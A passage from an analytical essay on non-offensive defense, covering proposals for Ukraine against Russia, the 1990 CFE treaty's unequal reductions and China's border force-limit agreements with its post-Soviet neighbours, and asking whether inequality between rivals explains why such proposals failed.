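| Tanks | 6,400 | 4,080 | 1,800 |
| Artillery | 6,415 | 4,040 | 1,615 |
| Combat aircraft | 3,450 | 1,090 | 260 |

The treaty allowed Russia only about 1.6 times as many tanks and guns in Europe as Ukraine. By the inequality used earlier, a wholly defensive Ukrainian army could have stopped that whole force if each of its units could hold off 1.6 attacking units. But the treaty did not limit Russian forces east of the Urals, and Russia could better afford to keep its army in working order. Unterseher, in *Ukraine* (2024), puts income per person in 2020 at about $28,000 in Russia and $13,000 in Ukraine, adjusted for prices. Since Russia also had more than three times as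 many people, its economy was about seven times as large.

### Russia's claims in the "near abroad"

Russia abandoned Gorbachev's promise of a defensive army soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 1993 President Boris Yeltsin approved a new military doctrine that dropped the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The doctrine treated both the expansion of military alliances and the mistreatment of Russian citizens in other countries as dangers to Russia, and it allowed Russia to station troops outside its borders. About 25 million ethnic Russians lived in the other successor states, which Russian officials called the "near abroad," so Moscow could find a reason to intervene in almost any of them.

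The doctrine exposes a weakness in Møller's scales. He ranked the protection of citizens abroad as "rather defensive," which makes sense for a country with a few thousand citizens overseas, but less sense when many of the people to be protected live just across the border and the protecting state decides whether they are in danger.

Russia was also acting on these claims. Unterseher lists its troops in Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria, its role in separating Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia, and its interruptions of energy supplies to discipline Armenia. He also cites the 1994 primer, which describes articles in the Russian military press about the formations the army would need to invade the near abroad "in a flash." He argues that NATO's expansion did not cause Russia's aggression, because much of that aggression came before the expansion. The timing supports him, though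 the expansion could still have made relations worse later.

Like the weaker side in the ten-to-one example, these states had little to offer Russia in exchange for restraint, so they needed a way to make an invasion fail.

### What the 1994 primer offered

Conetta and Unterseher wrote their primer, *Confidence-Building Defense*, for countries in this position. *Fundamental Design Principles of Confidence-Building Defense* (Conetta and Unterseher 1994) reproduces slides from their seminars in eastern Europe and the Netherlands. Knight and Conetta later restated the approach as four criteria. An army should not frighten its neighbors (non-provocation), and it should be strong enough for the threats it faces (sufficiency), hard to break (steadfastness) and cheap enough to maintain (affordability).

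Unterseher traces the reasoning back to Afheldt, who borrowed a test from Immanuel Kant. Under this test, a state should arm itself in a way it would be willing to see every other state copy. Two states that pass have little reason to attack first, because neither expects to be invaded later and neither has the weapons to cripple the other in a first strike. But a state like Russia, which benefits from its neighbors' fear, has no interest in arming itself this way.

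The spider-and-web design had changed a good deal by the time Unterseher applied it to Ukraine:

- In 1976 Afheldt proposed small infantry teams with guided anti-tank missiles, backed by rockets but without any mobile units.
- By the early 1980s Unterseher's group had added rapid-firing cannons and was planning for armored counterattack forces.
- From 1983 the group made the web denser toward the rear, so that resistance would increase as the invader advanced. This tied down many soldiers who might never see the enemy, so reservists would fill most of the rear positions.
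- In the late 1980s it replaced many of the short-range missiles with simpler weapons and with longer-range missiles guided through optical fibers.
- Since 1990 it has relied mainly on artillery with a range of up to about 70 kilometers, tied to fixed depots and communications, with only a small role for scattered infantry.

The last version suits Ukraine better than the first would have, because a country of 600,000 square kilometers with a shrinking population can keep most of its land within range of its guns but can't station infantry everywhere.

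### Finland and the other historical cases

In *Defensive Military Structures in Action*, first published in the primer, Conetta, Knight and Unterseher (1994) studied three major cases in which they thought defensive preparations had been decisive. The battles they covered include those in North Africa in 1942 and at Kursk in the Soviet Union in 1943. These battles are good evidence that prepared defenses can defeat armored attacks, but they are poor models for a small state because the winners were not weak and did not stay on the defensive. According to the paper, the British began one 12-day battle with two to four times their enemy's strength, and the Soviets had recaptured 100,000 square kilometers by the end of 1943. The paper treats Iraq's defeat in 1991 as a counterexample.

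Finland is more relevant. On November 30, 1939, the Soviet Union attacked it with 21 divisions and 450,000 troops. Stalin expected the war to last no more than two weeks, according to a War on the Rocks article. Small, mobile Finnish units that knew the forests cut up the Soviet columns, and in December the Finns stopped every attempt to break through their main line. The Red Army then spent more than a month preparing a new offensive and broke through in February 1940, according to Museo Militaria's *Winter war*. Finland made peace in March and gave up about a tenth of its territory.

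Unterseher puts Soviet casualties in the Winter War at more than 200,000 and Finnish casualties at about an eighth of that. He thinks the memory of these losses helped to dissuade the Soviet Union from invading Finland again near the end of the Second World War. The Red Army did launch a large offensive against the Finns in June 1944, but the Soviet Union settled for an armistice and never occupied the country. The Winter War probably helped to save Finland's independence, although Finland lost some of its land.

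The terrain limits how far the example applies elsewhere, including in eastern Ukraine, much of which is open steppe. Tuunainen, in *New approaches to the study of Arctic warfare*, describes the war as essentially sub-Arctic forest fighting, in which armies unprepared for deep snow and short days did badly.

Unterseher's other main example of a weaker defender on land is Vietnam in 1979. He says China invaded with 80,000 soldiers and 1,000 tanks and met mostly construction troops with light weapons and road-building explosives. The Chinese took nearly five weeks to reach an objective they had expected to take in days. By his figures, however, there were 200,000 of these troops, so the defenders were outnumbered only where the Chinese concentrated their attacks. China also wanted to punish Vietnam and leave, not conquer it.

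### Posen's plan for Ukraine

The most detailed early proposal for Ukraine came from Barry Posen, an American political scientist who knew the ideas of the non-offensive defense movement well but was not part of it. At a 1989 workshop in Washington, he responded to a talk in which Unterseher warned that cutting armies without restructuring them could make both sides more vulnerable to surprise attack. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, Posen agreed but thought a big shift toward Unterseher's model was not yet feasible.

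Posen (1996), in *A Defense Concept for Ukraine*, proposed a "strategic defense in depth." Ukrainian forces would fight a delaying action in the eastern half of Ukraine and then hold prepared positions west of the Dnipro. Unterseher reports that the plan called for about 50 infantry divisions of reservists, covered by a dozen heavy armored formations, and that Posen cited the spider-and-web design. The MIT Security Studies Program dates the original Russian-language publication to 1994 and released the essay in English in 2022, after the invasion.

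Posen proposed forces similar to those favored by the designers of non-offensive defense, but for a different reason. The designers wanted each side to stop frightening the other, while Posen wanted an aggressor to face heavy losses and high risks, whether or not it feared Ukraine. His argument fits an unequal rivalry better because it works even if the stronger side has nothing to fear.

He did not expect Ukraine to hold all its territory against every attack, and he thought that even the defense of western Ukraine would fail unless the country could produce or import enough fuel, ammunition and replacement weapons. The plan also had a serious political drawback, since it might have left Kharkiv and the industrial Donbas region in Russian hands.

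### What the new states did

Ukraine had more than 1,800 nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised not to use force or economic pressure against Ukraine. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had sent its last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

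The memorandum offered Ukraine "security assurances" but no American promise to defend it, as an article in Lawfare points out, so Unterseher overstates it by calling it a "legally binding guarantee." Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar assurances when they gave up the Soviet weapons on their land. In 1996 and 1997, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed agreements with China to limit forces near their borders.

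Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no ally, so it needed a strong conventional defense, but it let its forces decay. It sold weapons abroad, cut the army repeatedly and ended conscription in 2013. In March 2014 its acting defense minister said only about 6,000 of its infantry were ready for combat. A paper from the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, concludes that Ukraine neglected its conventional forces after giving up its nuclear warheads.

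Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which started with less, created volunteer territorial units much like a light version of the web, but treated them as a stopgap and joined NATO in 2004. This fits Møller's judgment that nothing the Baltic states did on their own could stop a determined Russian attack. Russia has since used force against Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but not against the Baltic members. The alliance is the most likely explanation, because the Baltic armies remained tiny.

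Belarus, where Conetta and Unterseher held one of their seminars, became Russia's ally and in 2022 let Russian troops attack Kyiv from its territory. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that in 2026 Belarus began openly preparing its own armed forces for war.

### 2014: restraint without a defense

In February and March 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea with almost no fighting. Russia then armed and reinforced separatists in the Donbas. Ukraine had been officially non-aligned since 2010, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Defending Ukraine in the Absence of NATO Security Guarantees* notes that it had been more or less neutral since 1991.

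This is strong evidence that restraint alone does not protect a weak state. It is weaker evidence against non-offensive defense, because all definitions of the term also require a credible defense. Ukraine in 2014 resembled South Africa after its reserves collapsed, except that Ukraine had a dangerous neighbor.

A better army might have deterred the attack in the Donbas, but Crimea would have been hard to save with any of the designs. Russia already had troops at the naval base it rented in Sevastopol, so it did not have to cross a defended border. Many Ukrainian soldiers on the peninsula also changed sides, and a network of local units depends on their loyalty.

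Russia's annexation of Crimea led some analysts to reject defense in depth altogether. The American Interest's *A Preclusive Strategy to Defend the NATO Frontier* (2014) argued that NATO's strength lay too far from the front to stop Russia from taking a few square kilometers of Lithuania, and that Russia would not believe a nuclear threat over so little. The objection also applies to Posen's plan, because a defender who plans to fall back invites an enemy to take the first strip of land and stop. It applies less to the Baltic proposals to defend from the border itself, which these countries need to do anyway because they are small.

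### 2022: a defense that worked but did not deter

Ukraine rebuilt its army after 2014 with American and British help. Most of the equipment suited non-offensive defense, including portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, transport vehicles and electronic reconnaissance equipment. By Unterseher's figures, Ukraine had about 180,000 soldiers, more than 70,000 national guard members and 900,000 reservists in February 2022.

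The Russian plan depended on speed. Airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv while armored columns drove toward the city on a few main roads, with little reconnaissance and supplies for only a short campaign. Well-armed Ukrainian light infantry defeated the landing and then attacked the columns. By mid-April, the Russians had left the north of the country. Ukraine had fewer than 100 combat aircraft against Russia's more than 1,300, but its ground-based missiles kept Russia from controlling the sky.

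The Project on Defense Alternatives says that the early evidence "strongly suggests" that Ukraine successfully used some of the main elements of confidence-building defense. That seems right for the battle of Kyiv, even though the people making the claim helped to invent the idea. But Ukraine also relied on hundreds of tanks and a great deal of heavy artillery.

The battle is also weaker evidence for a large defender's advantage than it looks, since Russia failed partly because it invaded a very large country with too few troops. Unterseher estimates that Russia had 240,000 to 250,000 deployable ground troops and about 40,000 mercenaries. That total is only about 1.15 times the number of Ukraine's soldiers and national guards combined. In The Dupuy Institute's historical data, attackers with a similar numerical advantage won only slightly more than half their battles.

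The defense did not deter the invasion, and Unterseher's theory of how wars begin may explain why. He argues that a government with a motive for war still considers whether it can win quickly and easily, and that its judgment depends on the information it gets. Vladimir Putin's intelligence services told him that Ukrainians were divided and would not fight hard. Stalin had made much the same mistake about Finland. In both cases the defense stopped the first attack but did not prevent it, because the attacker had not taken the defense seriously. A defensive posture therefore has to be visible and convincing to an enemy who may not want to believe in it, which is difficult when much of its strength lies in reservists, hidden positions and morale.

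From late 2022 the defender's advantage began to help Russia, because an invader who takes land quickly can then use defensive methods to keep it. Russia held almost a fifth of Ukraine and had half a year to build deep lines of trenches, minefields and obstacles. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive got little farther than those lines. Ukraine had done much better near Kharkiv in September 2022, where the Russians had prepared less thoroughly and precise artillery fire opened gaps for light infantry in fast vehicles.

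The war's toll supports Däniker's objection about Israel that a defender who fights at home suffers the damage at home. Unterseher's rough estimate for March 2024 is 340,000 Russians and 160,000 Ukrainians killed or wounded. But ten million Ukrainians had left their homes, and in 2023 the World Bank and the United Nations put the cost of rebuilding at $411 billion, 2.6 times Ukraine's annual output.

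### Did Russia attack out of fear?

Whether a less threatening Ukraine would have been safer depends partly on why Russia attacked. According to the encyclopedia entry *Barry Posen*, Posen sees the invasion as a preventive war, meant to stop Ukraine from joining NATO and possibly hosting nuclear missiles close to the Russian heartland. If he is right, the security dilemma contributed to the war, and a defensive, non-aligned Ukraine might have reduced the danger.

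Unterseher disagrees. He thinks Russia's leaders used fear of encirclement to justify ambitions they already had, and that they could not tolerate a democracy next door that Russians might want to imitate. If he is right, no change in Ukraine's weapons would reassure Moscow, and the design would matter only for its ability to stop an invasion.

The events of 2014 favor Unterseher, because Ukraine was then non-aligned, militarily weak and in no position to join NATO soon. Posen's account fits 2022 better, because by then Ukraine was getting stronger, had made joining NATO a constitutional goal and was receiving Western weapons. But a preventive motive is a problem for non-offensive defense too, because rebuilding a neglected army takes years and a hostile neighbor may attack before the work is finished.

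### A model force for postwar Ukraine

Unterseher's 2024 book sets out a non-aligned defense for Ukraine in unusual detail. He would abolish the separate army, navy and air force and put everyone under one command.

| Part of the force | Main equipment | Personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 360 guns and 180 rocket launchers | 25,500 |
| Mobile units | 39 battalions with up to 2,500 light armored vehicles | 21,450 |
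| Air defense | 360 missile launchers with a 50 km range | 10,500 |
| Coastal defense | 32 boats and 54 anti-ship missile launchers | 7,200 |
| Aircraft | 56 fighters, plus transport aircraft and helicopters | 7,100 |
| Headquarters, engineers, drones and special forces | At least 36 long-range drones | 19,300 |
| Supply, communications, training and medical care | Depots and a fiber-optic network | 64,200 |

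The force would total about 155,000 people, including 70,000 conscripts, and a local militia would add another 100,000 in an emergency. As in earlier versions of the design, the mobile units would depend on the fixed network. Unterseher expects the force to cost significantly less than the one Ukraine had before 2022, but he gives no budget.

The artillery has to cover about 500,000 square kilometers. By Unterseher's figures, each battery of six guns covers 5,000 square kilometers and each battery of six rocket launchers covers 15,000. All the batteries together cover 750,000, or 1.5 times the area, so an average point in Ukraine would be in range of one or two batteries, or about nine weapons. That is very few against a concentrated attack. A single stronghold in the 1991 plan for Saudi Arabia had 50 to 80 artillery pieces. Unterseher would group the batteries more closely along the likely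 invasion routes and add more if the danger grew, but the defense would then depend on guessing the routes correctly or moving guns in time.

The plan also has no tanks in its mobile units, although earlier versions of the spider did. Unterseher thinks the precise artillery and light troops that succeeded near Kharkiv can replace them. This combination has not yet done so against prepared lines, and he wants Ukraine to recover its occupied land as well as protect what it has. He gives small attack drones only a minor part, though by 2025 they were causing most casualties at the front. They would probably strengthen his design, because they are cheap, easy to disperse and deadly to armored columns.

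### Limits on troops and long-range weapons

Russia has repeatedly demanded limits on Ukraine's forces. In the talks of spring 2022, it wanted to limit Ukraine to 85,000 troops, 342 tanks and missiles with a range of no more than 40 kilometers. Ukraine proposed limits of 250,000 troops, 800 tanks and a missile range of 280 kilometers. An American draft peace plan of November 2025 set a ceiling of 600,000 troops, and European governments responded by proposing 800,000 in peacetime.

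These proposals use the language of restraint but do not follow the reasoning behind non-offensive defense. A troop ceiling reduces a country's ability to defend itself as well as its ability to attack, and none of the plans set a matching ceiling for Russia. Russia's 2022 terms would have banned even the 70-kilometer rocket artillery central to Unterseher's design, and their limit of 85,000 troops is only slightly more than half of his active force. The 2025 ceilings were much less dangerous because they were higher than any peacetime force he thinks Ukraine needs or can easily afford.

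Unterseher opposes heavy reliance on long-range strikes. He thinks they provoke escalation, make Ukraine dependent on foreign suppliers and often cost more than the targets they destroy. His example is a $1.5 million missile used on a $250,000 fuel depot that Russia can rebuild in a week. He would keep weapons with ranges of about 70 kilometers, which can hit the forces and supplies that directly affect the fighting at the front.

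His argument about cost and dependence has weakened since he wrote it. Ukraine now makes large numbers of its own long-range drones, and in June 2025 it used small ones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy bombers on their airfields. Such strikes can't seize territory, so by Møller's definition they are compatible with a non-offensive posture. The argument about escalation is stronger, since some of those bombers were part of Russia's nuclear force. Korsunsky writes in *And what is strategic depth for Ukraine?* that missiles and drones have changed what depth means. If Russia can hit any Ukrainian city from its own territory, Ukraine can't protect itself only by holding the front.

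Ukraine's offensive into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 more clearly broke Møller's rule of stopping at the border. It embarrassed the Russian government and drew in some Russian troops, but Ukraine had lost nearly all of the land by spring 2025. That outcome supports Møller's preference on military grounds.

### Armed neutrality or an alliance

*A 'Nuclear Umbrella' for Ukraine?* (Evangelista 2024) argues that a non-offensive defense would be safer for postwar Ukraine than NATO's nuclear protection because it gives Russia "no pretext" for an attack. The claim about pretexts is doubtful, since Russia justified its 2022 invasion partly with the false claim that fascists ruled Ukraine, and it can invent another reason whatever weapons Ukraine buys. The MIT Press Reader's *Beyond the "Nuclear Umbrella"* makes the better argument that the spider-and-web design would make the losses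 from conquest too heavy without risking nuclear war.

Most Ukrainians have wanted an alliance instead. Kazdobina (2025) reports in *Eine wacklige Konstruktion bis zur NATO* that support for joining NATO rose to 89% after the invasion. Ukraine applied for fast-track membership in September 2022, received only a vague promise the next year, and had signed 26 security agreements with partners by October 2024. European leaders have since offered to station troops in Ukraine after a ceasefire. Posen (2025) opposes this in *How Europe Can Deter Russia*, and Russia has long rejected the idea.

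Some proposals would have Ukraine stay out of NATO but remain heavily armed. A paper from Defense Priorities, an American research organization that favors military restraint, distinguishes a neutral Ukraine, which would bar foreign forces and limit its military cooperation with other countries, from a non-aligned one, which would join no formal alliance but could still have other security ties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Defending Ukraine in the Absence of NATO Security Guarantees* suggests layered defenses for the roughly 80% of the country that Ukraine still holds.

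NATO's eastern members have adopted parts of the design. UNITED24 Media's *NATO Prepares High-Tech No-Man's Zone on Its Eastern Border* describes a planned belt of sensors, armed drones and air defenses meant to weaken an attack before it reaches NATO's main forces. By April 2026 Estonia was spending 5% of its economic output on defense, and the Baltic states were building up local units modeled on Ukraine's, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Europe's risk zone*. A writer in War on the Rocks warns that crowding large armored forces into the Baltic states might invite a pre-emptive strike, and recommends confidence-building defense there because it offers few obvious targets.

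Non-offensive defense is still marginal in the wider debate. Two of the seven articles in Ethics and Armed Forces' *European Security in A Changing World Order* (2026) are about nuclear weapons, and none are about non-offensive defense.

For Ukraine, the choice between neutrality and non-alignment matters mainly because it could affect military supplies from abroad. Posen warned in the 1990s that Ukraine's defense would fail without foreign fuel and ammunition. By January 2024 European countries had promised or delivered about €50 billion in military aid and the United States about €40 billion, yet Ukraine was still short of shells and air-defense missiles. A peace agreement that let Ukraine keep 800,000 troops but restricted foreign deliveries could leave it weaker than one that allowed fewer troops and unlimited deliveries.

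## Was inequality the reason the proposals failed?

South Africa and Korea are evidence against the idea that non-offensive defense failed outside Europe because the rivals there were too unequal. The reasoning behind that idea is that restraint by a weak state adds little to a strong state's safety. But South Africa was stronger than all its neighbors combined, and its government still went further toward a defensive policy than any other in the five regions. The armies of North and South Korea were much closer in size, yet the two governments never began the cuts they had promised.

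The proposals also failed in different ways. South African planners examined a defensive force and rejected it. The Korean and Arab-Israeli talks broke down before anyone redesigned an army. The Gulf monarchies and Ukraine seem never to have seriously considered the idea in the 1990s. Inequality might explain why a government rejected the idea, but it doesn't explain well why a government never seriously considered it.

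### The five cases side by side

The table covers the 1990s unless it gives a later date. The measures of strength differ between columns, so they show each imbalance only roughly.

| | Southern Africa | Persian Gulf | Israel and its neighbors | Korea | Ukraine and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | South Africa stronger than all its neighbors combined | Iraq to Saudi Arabia: 6 to 1 in ground troops, about equal in spending | Israel to Syria: 6 to 1 in spending, 3 to 4 in mobilized troops | North to South: 1.6 to 1 in troops, 1 to 20 in output | Russia to Ukraine: 1.6 to 1 in permitted tanks, about 7 to 1 in output (2020) |
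| Who would have given up more | South Africa | Iran and Iraq, in Møller's plan | Israel, in land and nuclear weapons | North Korea, in most plans | Ukraine, which gave up its warheads |
| Outside protector | None | United States, for the monarchies | United States, informally, for Israel | United States, for the South | None, but Western arms after 2014 |
| Nuclear or chemical weapons | South Africa had given up its bombs | Iraqi chemical weapons | Israeli nuclear and Arab chemical weapons | Northern chemical and, later, nuclear weapons | Russian nuclear weapons |
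| Territorial aims | None of importance | Iraq claimed Kuwait | Golan, West Bank, Gaza, Jerusalem | Each claimed the whole peninsula | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 |
| Civil war or revolt | Angola, Congo, Lesotho | Iraq in 1991 | Lebanon, Palestinian uprising | None since 1953 | Donbas from 2014, with Russian troops |
| Standing negotiation | None on forces | None | Until about 1995, without Syria | About two years, ending in 1992 | Yes, under the 1990 European treaty |
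| Domestic resistance | Officers and arms makers | Rulers' fear of coups, American arms makers | An army that fought best by attacking | Southern critics of the 2018 limits | Little; neglect did more harm |

It is often unclear which side was stronger. In the Gulf, in Korea and around Israel, each side could find figures that suggested it was weaker, and so could expect the other to give up more.

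South Africa is also the only case without a serious territorial dispute. That difference fits the outcomes at least as well as the balance of forces does. A government that wants land, or expects to lose some, needs an army that can take or retake it, whatever the size of its neighbor. But South Africa also had a new government and no outside protector, so the table can't show which of these differences mattered most.

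### Three claims in one explanation

People who blame inequality may mean that strong states have no reason to accept restraint, that weak states can't safely rely on a purely defensive army, or that neither side believes the other. Each claim fits only some of the cases.

Russia is the best evidence that strong states have no reason to restrain themselves. It dropped Gorbachev's defensive promises soon after the Soviet collapse, and its small neighbors had little to offer in return for restraint. South Africa shows that a strong state may find other reasons to limit itself, though it still kept the ability to attack across the border. Domestic politics is probably a better explanation for keeping that ability than the neighbors' weakness, but that weakness may be why South African planners could ignore what the neighbors wanted.

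The claim that weak states can't afford a defensive posture is harder to defend. In Møller and colleagues' 1998 book, Stivachtis describes a "defence dilemma" alongside the security dilemma. Møller and colleagues use the term for the danger and expense of owning modern weapons, whatever a rival does. That expense is hardest on poor states, so a cheaper posture should appeal to them more than to rich ones. Saudi Arabia and Ukraine had enough soldiers for a defensive design. The claim holds better for the tiny Baltic states and for North Korea, which could not pay for defenses against American aircraft.

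Distrust greatly hurt the proposals' chances in Korea and the Middle East, but it was a separate obstacle from inequality, since equal rivals distrust each other too. Inequality can make distrust worse because misplaced trust is more dangerous for the weaker side. If Ukraine wrongly trusted Russia, it could lose its independence, while Russia faced no such danger from Ukraine.

### The European treaty's unequal cuts

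The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe seems to contradict the idea that the side with more weapons will not accept larger cuts. *Reduction Years*, a chapter of a treaty history on the Federation of American Scientists website, gives the weapons each alliance declared and the cuts each had to make.

| | NATO held | Warsaw Pact held | Ceiling for each | NATO cuts | Warsaw Pact cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
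| Tanks | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,000 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 34,453 | 42,949 | 30,000 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 26,953 | 20,000 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,800 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 1,701 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 87,839 | 113,166 | 78,800 | 12,914 | 34,665 |

The Warsaw Pact had to cut 2.7 times as many weapons as NATO, giving up 31% of its declared weapons compared with NATO's 15%. Most of NATO's share was equipment that West Germany had just acquired from East Germany, so the older members gave up very little. The difference would have been even larger if NATO had not chosen ceilings below the ones the treaty required.

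The Soviet Union reduced its obligations under the CFE Treaty by moving more than 57,000 weapons east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply, before signing it. If it had left them in place, the Warsaw Pact would have declared about 170,000 weapons, nearly twice NATO's total. A US Senate committee's report, in FAS's *The CFE Treaty*, says officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the treaty required it to destroy only about 23,000. The committee thought the transfers had several causes, including Soviet withdrawals from eastern Europe and a wish to avoid destroying equipment.

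NATO governments suspected cheating. When the two sides exchanged data in November 1990, American officials thought the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low, according to the same history on the FAS site. The Soviet Union had also reassigned some tanks and artillery to naval units and argued that the treaty did not cover them. Ratification stalled until June 1991, when Soviet negotiators agreed to count the naval equipment and to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals. NATO could watch that destruction only by satellite.

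The signatories carried out most of the treaty. By May 1996 they had eliminated more than 58,000 weapons, according to FAS, more than the original total for both sides. American inspectors alone took part in 153 inspections in 1993 and 153 in 1994. Russia's holdings in the treaty area fell from 42,692 weapons in July 1992 to about 25,300 in November 1995. American holdings in Europe fell even faster, from 12,846 to 4,718, although the treaty did not require cuts that deep.

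Three things might explain why the East accepted this: overall parity, Soviet politics and money. The Warsaw Pact had more tanks, but NATO was richer and both alliances had nuclear weapons, so equal ceilings did not leave the Soviet Union defenseless against NATO. In that sense the rivalry was equal, and the treaty is little evidence of what Russia would concede to Estonia. But the two blocs had been roughly equal for years while their talks on conventional forces achieved almost nothing, so parity can't explain why talks succeeded in 1990.

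Soviet politics and finances had changed. Gorbachev needed to save money and had announced troop withdrawals before the treaty talks opened. The FAS history warns against giving the treaty too much credit, because governments made their deepest cuts for their own economic and strategic reasons. Most likely, parity made large cuts acceptable, while a shortage of money and a new leader made them attractive. Few of the five regional cases had both parity and these incentives to cut.

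The years after 1991 provide a further test, because Russia had to make cuts without its allies or the other Soviet republics. Although it was now weaker than NATO, it still met its overall limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft. It did worse in the Caucasus, where its neighbors were much weaker. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, compares Russia's forces in the treaty's flank zone, which included the North Caucasus, with the limits Russia accepted in 1999.

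| Russia's flank zone | 1999 limit | October 1999 | December 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,300 | 1,493 | 1,294 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 2,140 | 3,534 | 2,044 |
| Artillery | 1,680 | 1,985 | 1,557 |

Russia had sent the extra weapons to fight rebels in Chechnya, so that civil war explains the excess at least as well as the weakness of Georgia or Azerbaijan does. Russia's failure to complete promised withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova is better evidence that it felt less bound toward small states. NATO members refused to ratify a revised version of the treaty until Russia withdrew. SIPRI concluded in 2003 that the treaty had limited Russia's ability to pressure its neighbors, though not always successfully. The small states had this protection because they belonged to a treaty that strong states cared about, but the protection did not last. Russia suspended its participation in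 the treaty in 2007 and invaded Georgia the next year.

### China's border agreements

In April 1996, China signed an agreement in Shanghai with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan on building military confidence along their borders, which are more than 7,600 kilometers long according to China Daily (2017). The five governments agreed on force limits in Moscow a year later. Their populations and armies differed far more in size than those of the two European blocs.

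Both agreements apply to a strip 100 kilometers deep on each side of the border. Within it, the 1996 text in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996) bans exercises directed against the other side and limits the size of the rest. No more than one regiment may practice with live ammunition within 15 kilometers of the border, and neither side may station new units other than border guards within 10 kilometers. A government must give ten days' notice before bringing 9,000 or more outside troops into the strip, and must invite observers to the largest exercises. If one side asks about something suspicious, the other must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency.

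The 1997 agreement added ceilings, which are the same for China as for the other four countries combined. The eastern sector is the Russian-Chinese border east of Mongolia, and the western sector includes China's borders with the three Central Asian states.

| Limit on each side | Eastern sector | Western sector |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and air force personnel | 119,400 | 11,000 |
| Border guards | 38,500 | 16,500 |
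| Tanks | 3,810 | 90 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 5,670 | 220 |
| Artillery | 4,510 | 30 |
| Tactical rocket launchers | 96 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 434 | 0 |
| Largest exercise (1996 agreement) | 40,000 troops | 4,000 troops or 50 tanks |

The limits on armored vehicles and helicopters do not cover those of the border guards, which have their own small quotas. The agreement also excludes strategic missiles, long-range aircraft and the navy (Business Standard, 1997), except for warships on the border rivers.

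A joint control group checks compliance through inspections and exchanges of data. The governments keep the data secret. Inspectors may not enter two "sensitive zones" at Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, where Russia has headquarters and communications facilities. The cuts began in August 1999, and the control group confirmed in November 2001 that they were complete. Dmitri Trofimov, writing for SIPRI, found that inspectors had reported no violations, only small technical discrepancies. By 2017 the parties had carried out more than 140 inspections, according to China Daily.

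The system still works. After a 2025 meeting, the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said troop levels remained below the limits, according to Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*. Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* reports that Chinese officers inspected bases in Russia's Far East, including an air-defense missile unit, in June 2026. Outsiders must rely on the governments' troop figures, but the system has produced nearly thirty years of visits, more than either the Korean or the Middle Eastern talks did.

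### Why such unequal states agreed

The agreements were much less unequal than the list of signatories suggests. The four former Soviet states negotiated as one party, so Kyrgyzstan faced China alongside Russia. According to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*, Russia could have 3,810 of the 3,900 tanks on their side. The agreements were therefore mainly a balance between two nuclear powers. The Central Asian states had joined a negotiation that China and the Soviet Union began in 1989.

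The limits also required very little change. Russia planned to cut its forces in the strip by 15%, but Trofimov notes that the ceilings were close to what it already had there. China kept only border defenses in the strip, so it could have added troops without breaking the agreement. The strip would have had to be about 300 kilometers deep to limit China's regular army. Russia could not accept that and wanted the strip as narrow as possible, because much of its army and military infrastructure lay within 25 kilometers of the border. Trofimov concludes that the cuts were only a confidence-building measure.

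Even so, the western limits were useful to the Central Asian states. China could keep no more than 90 tanks within 100 kilometers of their borders, and bringing in more would give them some warning and a clear violation to protest. China had a reason to offer these limits that had nothing to do with the Central Asian armies. M. Taylor Fravel, an American political scientist, found in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually taking less than half of the disputed land. It compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, when its power was growing fast.

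Fravel argues that China's leaders made concessions when they felt insecure at home. In his account, separatist violence in Xinjiang, the Chinese region next to Central Asia, made them want neighbors who would deny support to the rebels. Mazzocco reaches a similar conclusion in a thesis and adds that China dropped many of its original claims in Central Asia. Fravel was explaining compromises over land, but the same motive could also explain the limits on troops. China settled its borders with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan between 1996 and 2001, while it was negotiating and carrying out the military limits.

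Russia had its own motives. It knew it was weak east of the Urals and wanted to keep selling weapons to China. It also used the 1997 agreement to criticize NATO's expansion, presenting the agreement as a better way to handle security than enlarging military blocs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997).

These agreements show that a strong state may accept limits alongside weak ones when the limits require little of it and the weak states can give it something it wants, but not that it will give up forces it values. Because Russia and the Central Asian states counted as one party, the agreements didn't limit the Russian troops facing Kazakhstan. Some people suggested adding Mongolia, a weak state between Russia and China, but neither country's defense ministry wanted inspections along another border.

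### Other explanations

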